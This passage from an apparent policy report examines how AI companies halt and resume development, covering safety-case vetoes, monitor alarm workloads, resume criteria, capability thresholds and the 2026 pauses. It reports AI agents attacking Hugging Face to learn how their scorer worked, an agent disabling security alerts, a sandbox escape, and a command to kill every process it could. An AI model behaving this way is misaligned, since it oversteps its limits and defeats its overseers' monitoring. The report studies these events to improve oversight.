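4. Senior leaders review the case, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

The company should have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security hole.

Individual vetoes make it easier to stop a dangerous run. Suppose a safety case has a fatal flaw and each of three leaders has a 50% chance of noticing it. If their judgements are independent, at least one will notice 87.5% of the time. The real figure would be lower because they read the same document and may overlook the same things, which is a good reason to give them the dissent as well. The vetoes also block more sound runs. If each leader wrongly objects to 10% of them, again independently, the company would block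 27%.

Some of the people with vetoes may also be responsible for the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the leaders in charge, such as the head or vice-president of research, should be held accountable in their performance reviews for the safety case and any incident. This gives them a reason to be careful, but they also have a reason to want the run to finish.

A review like this can become a formality, which Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety". They argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not simply because it didn't crash in tests, whereas many AI safety cases rely on finding no problems in the finished system. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this by covering how the company trains the model, but they apply only to reinforcement learning, and Feakins and colleagues warn against separate safety cases for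 stages that affect one another. They also cite Greenblatt's more basic objection that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead of writing safety cases. The written dissent may help because it requires someone to look for evidence against the team's conclusion.

### What is in force and what outsiders have checked

OpenAI presents the 30-minute rule and its expanded monitoring as current practice. Control Room operates across its research systems, and the company requires an approved safety case for every research job that runs agents. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the rule of refusing all requests during a Control Room failure at first covered only frontier research and was due to extend to other research within days.

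OpenAI was still introducing the dissent, the vetoes and the automatic pause for unanswered alerts when it published the guidelines, and it expected to revise them. Its standard for safety cases is still aspirational, and it acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. A research job can therefore have the approved safety case that OpenAI requires without anyone outside the company knowing how strong that case is.

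CIOL found no independent test results for Control Room and no figures on how many jobs it has stopped or how many of those stops were false alarms. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* notes that OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident also lacks published independent validation.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months and will test several claims, including that monitors could detect reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards. They are allowed to publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential evidence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access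 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

### How much review a loop creates

In the example loop, the detector with a 1% false-alarm rate produces 0.18 real alarms and about 1 false alarm a day. Reviewing them at 4 hours each takes 4.7 hours a day. The table shows how the workload grows with the false-alarm rate. The last column assumes that the whole loop pauses during each review and that reviewers are available day and night.

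| False-alarm rate | Alarms per 100 candidates | Share of alarms that are real | Review hours | Share of time the loop runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 15% | 4.7 | 84% |
| 2% | 2.2 | 8% | 8.7 | 73% |
| 5% | 5.2 | 3.5% | 20.7 | 54% |

Over a year, the first row is work for about one full-time reviewer and the last for about four.

If only the flagged candidate waits and the rest of the loop continues, alarms can form a queue. One reviewer who works eight hours every day can complete two reviews, so the queue grows without limit once the false-alarm rate passes about 1.8%. Delays become serious before that. If alarms arrive at random and each review takes S hours, the average wait before a review starts is

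ρS / (2(1 − ρ)),

where ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. At a 1% false-alarm rate, ρ is 0.59 and the wait is about 3 working hours. At 1.7%, ρ is 0.94 and the wait is about 30 working hours, or nearly four days. Alarms that accumulate overnight would make it longer.

A short first look can save much of this time. Suppose responders spend 30 minutes on each alarm and conclusively dismiss 80% of the false ones. Only the remaining alarms need a full review, so the daily workload falls from 4.7 hours to 2.1 at the 1% false-alarm rate, and from 20.7 to 7.3 at 5%. The saving disappears if responders start dismissing real alarms to keep up.

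Software teams already complain that review is falling behind. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study that followed one company over time, states the complaint in its title. The practitioner writing collected in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) includes an article titled "AI Code Review Is the New Bottleneck". These opinions show that the problem is widely felt, but they don't measure how many faults tired or hurried reviewers miss.

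### Whether reviewers stay alert

The best measurements of alertness come from other kinds of work. Hospital staff and the example loop's reviewers face similar odds that an alarm is false. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew and colleagues (2014) examined 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms in intensive care and found that 89% were false.

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less carefully as alarms accumulate. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied it in doctors who received automatic reminders while treating patients. With each additional reminder in a visit, doctors became about 30% less likely to accept one, and repeated reminders for the same patient reduced acceptance further. However, they found no sign that doctors gradually stopped responding to a newly introduced alert. This suggests that repetition causes much of the fatigue, so a development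 loop should group alarms with the same cause into one case.

Reviewers can also miss faults because the faults are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to find tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

If code reviewers behaved similarly, a more sensitive detector might catch no more faults in practice. One setting in the earlier example catches 90% of harmful changes with a 1% false-alarm rate, and the other catches 99% with a 5% false-alarm rate. Real alarms make up 15% of all alarms at the first setting and about 4% at the second. Interpolating between the baggage results, reviewers would wrongly dismiss about 14% of real alarms at the first setting and 22% at the second. The detector and reviewers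 together would catch about 77% of harmful changes at either setting, but the second would require more than four times as many review hours. Reading code is very different from glancing at an image, so the exact figures won't apply, but engineers should measure the detector and its reviewers together.

Over-trust in automation is a related problem that gets worse when the automation usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people monitor an automated system in a flight simulation while doing other tasks. They missed many more of its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They detected failures well when monitoring was their only task. Responders checking an investigating agent's conclusions should therefore not have to run experiments at the same time.

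Engineers can test whether reviewers are alert by inserting known faults among the alarms, as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans. One planted fault every two days would add an average of 2 hours of review a day to the example loop. It would also raise the share of alarms that contain a fault from 15% to about 40%, which may itself help reviewers stay alert.

### When work may resume

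A resume criterion is a rule, set in advance, for what reviewers must establish before a halted loop may run again. It should require more than that the signal has fallen below the halt level, because the halt itself lowers the signal. For example, under the rule that halts a loop at three connection attempts in a calendar day, the count returns to zero after midnight whatever caused the alarm, because a stopped loop makes no attempts.

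A signal can also fall because the alarm has stopped working. OpenAI describes an agent that a user told not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts.

For the example loop, a resume criterion could require all of the following:

- Reviewers can explain the alarm, and engineers have removed the cause.
- The repaired safeguards detect a replay of the incident and several variations that the engineers did not see while making the repair.
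- The evaluator, logs and error-budget record are intact.
- Engineers have quarantined the suspect versions and their descendants, and have traced any training data or grades those versions produced.
- A reviewer who does not work on the loop has approved the restart in writing and set a date for checking it again.

OpenAI's September guidelines recommend looking for the cause of misbehaviour that emerged in training by removing or repeating parts of the training to see whether the behaviour changes. They also call for publishing the findings and informing affected outsiders as soon as possible. If reviewers can't find the cause, they can still allow a restart with fewer permissions, so that a recurrence would do less harm. OpenAI was able to describe the cause of the September breach, but still cut the models off from the internet when training resumed on 1 October.

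OpenAI's report on its model for long tasks gives more detail about a decision to resume. Engineers added new tests and a new monitor, and trained the model to remember instructions for longer. They then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

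The replay is useful but limited evidence. OpenAI does not say how many situations it covered, and even 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a miss rate of 14%. The model also did not always repeat its original behaviour. An uneventful replay may therefore not have tested the safeguards at all, so only replays in which the misbehaviour recurs should count.

The severity ratings are also questionable. One of the misses rated low-severity was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill. It did no damage only because it timed out before running. Reviewers deciding whether to resume should judge an action by what it would have done, since the next attempt might succeed.

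The new monitor can pause a session, and the user can then review it and continue if the alarm was false. This is convenient for minor interruptions, but an alarm about a security boundary needs an independent reviewer because the user is often the person most eager for the result.

A trial period after the restart can reveal whether a frequent fault remains. If the fault from the connection example were still there, with 8% of candidates attempting an unapproved connection, the chance that none of 36 candidates would attempt one is only 5%. The loop takes about nine hours to test that many, and a healthy loop would pass about 70% of the time. But a trial period is a poor way to rule out rare harm, because reviewers would have to inspect about 1,500 candidates (15 days' output) and find none harmful to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.2% are harmful.

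Work can resume in stages. In August, OpenAI moved its safety and alignment research into the newly secured systems first. Approval should lapse when the loop switches to a substantially more capable model because, as OpenAI acknowledges, evidence that was convincing for one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

### Changing the halt criterion

After several false alarms, the people running the loop will want to raise the halt threshold, and they may be right. OpenAI made the first safeguards for its long-task model deliberately conservative and later tuned them to interrupt less often. But people can also loosen a criterion to restart a run that should stay halted, so reviewers should use the old criterion to decide whether to resume before they consider changing it.

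If the operators make the example loop halt after four connection attempts in a day instead of three, the chance of a false alarm on a given day in a healthy loop falls from 8% to 2%. For a fault that raises the attempt rate to 8%, the chance of missing it on a given day rises only from 1% to 4%. But for a fainter fault that raises the rate to 3%, that chance rises from 42% to 65%. An approver who sees only the figures for the larger fault would therefore underestimate how much the change weakens detection.

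The team that runs the loop can propose such a change and supply these figures, but someone accountable for any harm a missed fault could cause should approve it. That person should first see how the new level performs on past real alarms and newly planted faults. The written record should state the expected rates of false alarms and missed detections so that later reviewers can compare them with what happened. Any responding team should be able to tighten the criterion immediately because, unlike an unnecessary halt, a missed fault may cause harm that can't be undone.

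## Capability thresholds and training pauses at AI companies

AI companies set halt criteria for whole training programmes as well as for single loops. The usual trigger is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has promised to strengthen safeguards or halt. Stopping can set a company back by weeks and reduce its lead over rivals, so the decision depends on competition as well as on evidence about the model.

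### From a feared harm to a threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025, covers only severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an ability if the harm it could lead to is plausible, measurable, severe, beyond what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It tracks three: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For cybersecurity, the company gets from the feared harm to a rule as follows:

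1. Staff write a threat model, an account of how the ability could cause harm. In this case a single attacker uses a model to break into military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI itself.
2. They describe the ability that would make this possible. A model is at the Critical level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.
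3. Automated tests measure simpler skills that stand in for this ability. Staff choose in advance the score that suggests a model may have reached the threshold.
4. If the scores leave doubt, experts examine the model by hand or outside evaluators test it.
5. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and recommends a response, which the company's leaders accept or reject.

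OpenAI's response at the Critical level is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI's advisory group weighs all the evidence, not just the test score, when judging whether a model has crossed a threshold. Testers may miss an ability that a better prompt or better tools would reveal, so OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

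The Critical rule has gaps as a halt criterion. "Further development" could mean work on one model or on every model of similar strength. The company also writes the safeguard standard it must meet to resume development.

The self-improvement threshold is the most directly relevant to development loops. OpenAI's early sign that a model has reached the Critical level is a research agent better than any human scientist. The late sign is a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), sustained for several months. If "several months" means three, the company will have built about three generations before it can confirm the late sign. A timely halt therefore depends on the early sign, which is harder to measure.

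Anthropic uses a lower threshold, a sustained twofold acceleration of research due to AI. A generation that used to take 20 weeks would then take 10, compared with 4 in OpenAI's example. Anthropic may be close to this threshold, since METR found in November that its models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*. But METR's figure is a subjective estimate, and its error could easily exceed the difference between "nearly twice" and "twice".

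### When the policies require training to stop

OpenAI's framework requires a halt only at the Critical level. At the High level, training can continue under security controls. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, defines harm much more broadly, as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. OpenAI states that it does not deploy a model if the risk is excessive, so the broader definition mainly affects release.

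Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The halt criterion therefore also depends on the size of Anthropic's lead, which the company can only estimate because rivals keep their best models secret. Anthropic may rarely have such a lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing in November that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

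Google DeepMind tests for warning signs below its thresholds so that staff have time to prepare. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, allowed the company to pause development if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, but it also allowed other responses, such as more precise tests. A 2025 revision extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

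OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its requirements for a capability if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

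The reasoning is that strict safeguards at one company achieve less when the same ability is available elsewhere. But the least careful developer can then influence everyone's standards. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 9 out of 10 and a rival released a similar model with safeguards rated 3, the last condition would allow OpenAI to drop to 4. The condition on overall risk is supposed to prevent such a large drop, but OpenAI also judges whether that condition is met. The clause could also shorten a halt at the Critical level, which lasts until safeguards reach a required standard, because it lets OpenAI lower that standard.

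SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, graded 12 such policies in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The 65 criteria, drawn from practice in other safety-critical industries, cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing that process. The policies scored between 8% and 35%. A policy that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could improve considerably by copying one another.

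One of the most common gaps SaferAI found was the lack of a clear capability threshold for pausing development. METR's comparison of 12 policies found conditions for halting in eight of them. The two findings are compatible because METR recorded whether a policy contained such conditions, while SaferAI graded their quality. SaferAI's scores also cover only written policies, and a company might halt promptly despite a vague policy or ignore a precise one.

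### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with agents it believed were isolated. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) stresses that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group's success.

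The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The halts that followed came too late to prevent the harm, though they could prevent a similar attack.

Amodei argues that every leading AI company should act as if the incident had happened to it. He thinks a more capable swarm with the same disposition could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He heads a competing company, Anthropic, and gives no calculation for this forecast. However, Anthropic had similar trouble, and disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

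### The halts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work several times in the second half of 2026, mostly in response to incidents.

| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Criterion fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the break-in | Discovery that its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Frontier research runs with code execution or online tools; training to prepare the latest models for release | Two weeks for the release training; the other runs varied | No |
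| OpenAI, August | It could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber level | Internal Astra work under weaker controls; the largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August for the large run | In part |
| OpenAI, September | An agent in training reached a public chatbot | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | Only for the affected run |
| Anthropic, from July | Breaches during its own tests | External cyber evaluations; higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | None known |
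| Anthropic, disclosed 30 November | A decision to raise its security and alignment standards | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | No |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, attributes the pause OpenAI announced on 18 August to a model's escape from its sandbox, and reports that the company moved resources to safety. OpenAI required a separate review of each workload before resuming the research runs with tools.

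The August restrictions on Astra are the clearest case of a capability threshold affecting development. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level and paused internal work that did not meet its tighter controls. The April 2025 framework calls for a halt to all further development at that level until suitable safeguards exist, but OpenAI stopped only part of the work and let the rest continue under stricter conditions. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, formally classed Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers two days later. This is consistent with the framework if OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards by then. OpenAI also decides which safeguards are adequate, so the threshold affected the conditions of the work more than whether it went ahead.

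OpenAI's September pause went beyond any published criterion. A serious alert stopped the affected activity, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule required. OpenAI then also suspended other work on its most capable models and promised to resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. It resumed the work on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet. Confidence is a weak criterion for resuming because outsiders can't tell when it has been met, but removing internet access was a concrete change that would limit the harm from another failure.

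Accounts of the cause differ slightly. The Greek technology site InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of incidents, including the chatbot query. If that is right, the query may have been the last of several incidents that together led to the pause, much as a cumulative-sum detector triggers on accumulated evidence. However, OpenAI has not described a rule for adding incidents up.

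Anthropic's pretraining delay had no such trigger. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that Anthropic decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time, and that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. In early December, the delay was the only halt in the table that was clearly still in effect.

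According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*, the company has used the time to build restricted computing clusters that protect its model weights, and it is replacing outside software with its own. Before using major algorithmic advances in training, it is also checking whether they are safe and how easily people can monitor the resulting models. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety projects and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. These transfers may slow its capability research even after pretraining begins.

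Outsiders cannot confirm the length of the delay. Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic knew the original start date and will see training begin. The blog also notes that the company's stock market filing of 26 October already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. A false statement in such a filing carries legal penalties, so the delay is more likely to be real. But the filing doesn't show that the original schedule was realistic, and a company running late for other reasons could describe the same six weeks as caution.

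OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was a release decision, so it does not belong in the table. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models and held back the full internal deployment of one model. The internal restriction matters more for a development loop, because a company may still use a model to build its successor even if customers can't use it.

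### The case for halting alone

A company that finds a serious fault in its model has evidence that nobody else has, and it can act immediately. Some of the danger also comes from that model alone, and the company can reduce it whatever rivals do. For example, it can stop its agents from breaking into another company by shutting them down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in an essay quoted by Pedro (2026) that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he also argues that broader interventions are required.

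The benefit of a halt depends on what the company does during it. Suppose five companies each have the same chance of causing a serious accident in a year, and one of them stops for six weeks. If it changes nothing else, its own risk that year falls by about 12%, and the expected number of accidents across all five falls by about 2%. If it also uses the six weeks to make changes that halve its risk for the rest of the year, its own risk falls by 56% and the total by 11%, mostly because of those changes.

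Amodei makes a similar argument about slowing down. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about deception or cyberattacks from models too weak to carry them out. Current models fail in ways worth studying. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained them even an extra year or two before models became critically capable. He calls this pacing, meaning that companies can keep training models while taking enough time to make them safe.

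A halt may also influence competitors. In his second essay, Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which good safety practices help a company recruit staff, so others copy them. There is some evidence for this in the response to Anthropic's September promise to admit outside evaluators. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman quickly promised the same for OpenAI, and that Elon Musk, who leads xAI, expressed agreement without announcing a policy. But admitting evaluators costs far less than stopping a training run, and there is no comparable evidence that companies copy each other's pauses. Anthropic's delay came after OpenAI's September pause, but InfoCom reports that Anthropic told TechCrunch it had decided independently of any security incidents.

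### The case that rivals defeat a lone halt

If a rival soon builds an equally dangerous model, a company's halt postpones the danger by no more than the company's lead. A six-week delay uses up nearly half of a three-month lead. The company that stops also loses influence over how the technology develops, and if it was the more careful one, average caution among the leading companies falls.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. The first reason applies to a pause by one country or company but is much weaker if everyone stops. thezvi therefore asks Amodei whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. thezvi also thinks the United States has a larger lead over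 China than Amodei allows for, which would make it easier to stop.

One response is to promise a halt only if others join. In June, Anthropic called for a temporary slowdown at the frontier of AI development. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* reports that David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, complained that the company warned of disaster while racing ahead. It also reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus argued that Anthropic wanted people to discuss an option it did not plan to take. Tech Trenches argues that if a pledge depends on every rival joining, one refusal frees the company from keeping it. Even if each of four rivals independently had an 80% chance of joining, the chance that all four would join would be only 41%.

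Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop, regardless of what its rivals do, if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find this out. The promise has the same defect as "stop if behaviour is concerning", since it does not specify what observation, at what level, would trigger a stop.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that slowing AI development is no substitute for stopping it. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near a cliff, where slowing to 50 km/h would not be enough. After reading Amodei's second essay, he thought the slowdown on offer was closer to 85 km/h. The comparison is persuasive if nobody can tell where the danger begins, but if tests can give some warning, a slower pace leaves more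 time to test and react, as in the calculation of the longest safe gap between checkpoints.

Others want governments to prepare for a collective slowdown without ordering one yet. More than 1,300 employees of US frontier AI companies signed a letter calling for international work on the tools to pace automated AI development. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan point out that the letter relies on three claims: companies are close to automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and the ability to slow it down is a good remedy. They consider all three uncertain and acknowledge that slower progress could delay cures and other benefits. They therefore favour measures that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. Tools to verify a pause would qualify, because governments could develop them before anyone has to stop.

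### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's legislative proposal has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace frontier AI development more generally. The speed limit is the waiting period described earlier. It would last 60 to 90 days under the proposal and lasts 14 days in Anthropic's experiment.

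A wait is useful mainly because it lets people study a model before it helps build the next one. Häggström considers 14 days far too short for this. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, and six 90-day waits to 540 days, or about a year and a half. Either would delay the dangerous level without preventing it, so waiting helps only if safety research makes enough progress in the meantime.

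Other parts of the proposal could give outsiders control over a halt. As Mathur describes it, companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security before training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. Regulators could block training, internal deployment or commercial release if they found the risk unacceptable, so a company could no longer lift every halt by itself. This would also address much of the competitive objection within one country, because the company's rivals there would face the same rules.

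Much would depend on the quality of the assessments. thezvi supports independent audits but doubts that lawmakers can specify a risk report that a determined company could not game. Regulators would also need staff who can recognise a weak argument, and they would face the same trade-off as the companies between false alarms and missed detections. They will tend to order halts too often if the public blames them for accidents but not for delays, and too rarely if they are under pressure to protect a national lead.

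### OpenAI's capability limit

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They worry that a system far beyond human understanding could escape human control even if it followed human intentions. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the limit could rise as safeguards improve and human capabilities grow. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building a system beyond the current limit.

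This rule stops development by default at a series of thresholds. Unlike a 90-day wait, which ends regardless of what researchers have learned, a capability limit stays in place until someone produces the required evidence. It could hold up development indefinitely if nobody found a way to make stronger systems safe. Altman and Brockman accept that consequence in principle, since they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

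They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, because OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models grow more capable. To locate the thresholds they suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. If p<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it, the perplexity over N tokens is

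exp(−(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) / N).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and better prediction lowers perplexity. Developers can calculate it with little compute during training, long before a model is ready for a full set of tests. Perplexity also changes smoothly, which makes it easier to predict from smaller models than success at a particular task.

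Comparing companies is difficult, as Pachocki acknowledges in InfoCom's account. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with log probabilities that add up to −2,600 for each. The perplexity is 7.4 if one company's software divides the passage into 1,300 tokens, but 13.5 if the other's divides it into 1,000. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would correct this, but the companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of their models had seen. OpenAI has published its models' progress on the measure, but the values come from internal code that outsiders cannot check.

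Perplexity also misses gains that do not come from better prediction. Pachocki gives step-by-step reasoning as an example. Changes to a harness are another, because they leave the model's perplexity on any fixed text unchanged. A loop like the Darwin Gödel Machine could therefore far exceed the intended limit without triggering it, so the other evaluations would have to catch such gains.

The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limit or what role governments would have. OpenAI wants common standards partly because in September it paused, at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other companies applied comparable rules. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had already called that month for shared measurements and incident reporting across countries. Until companies agree on such standards, each still decides for itself when it has reached a threshold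 and what it must do before training continues.
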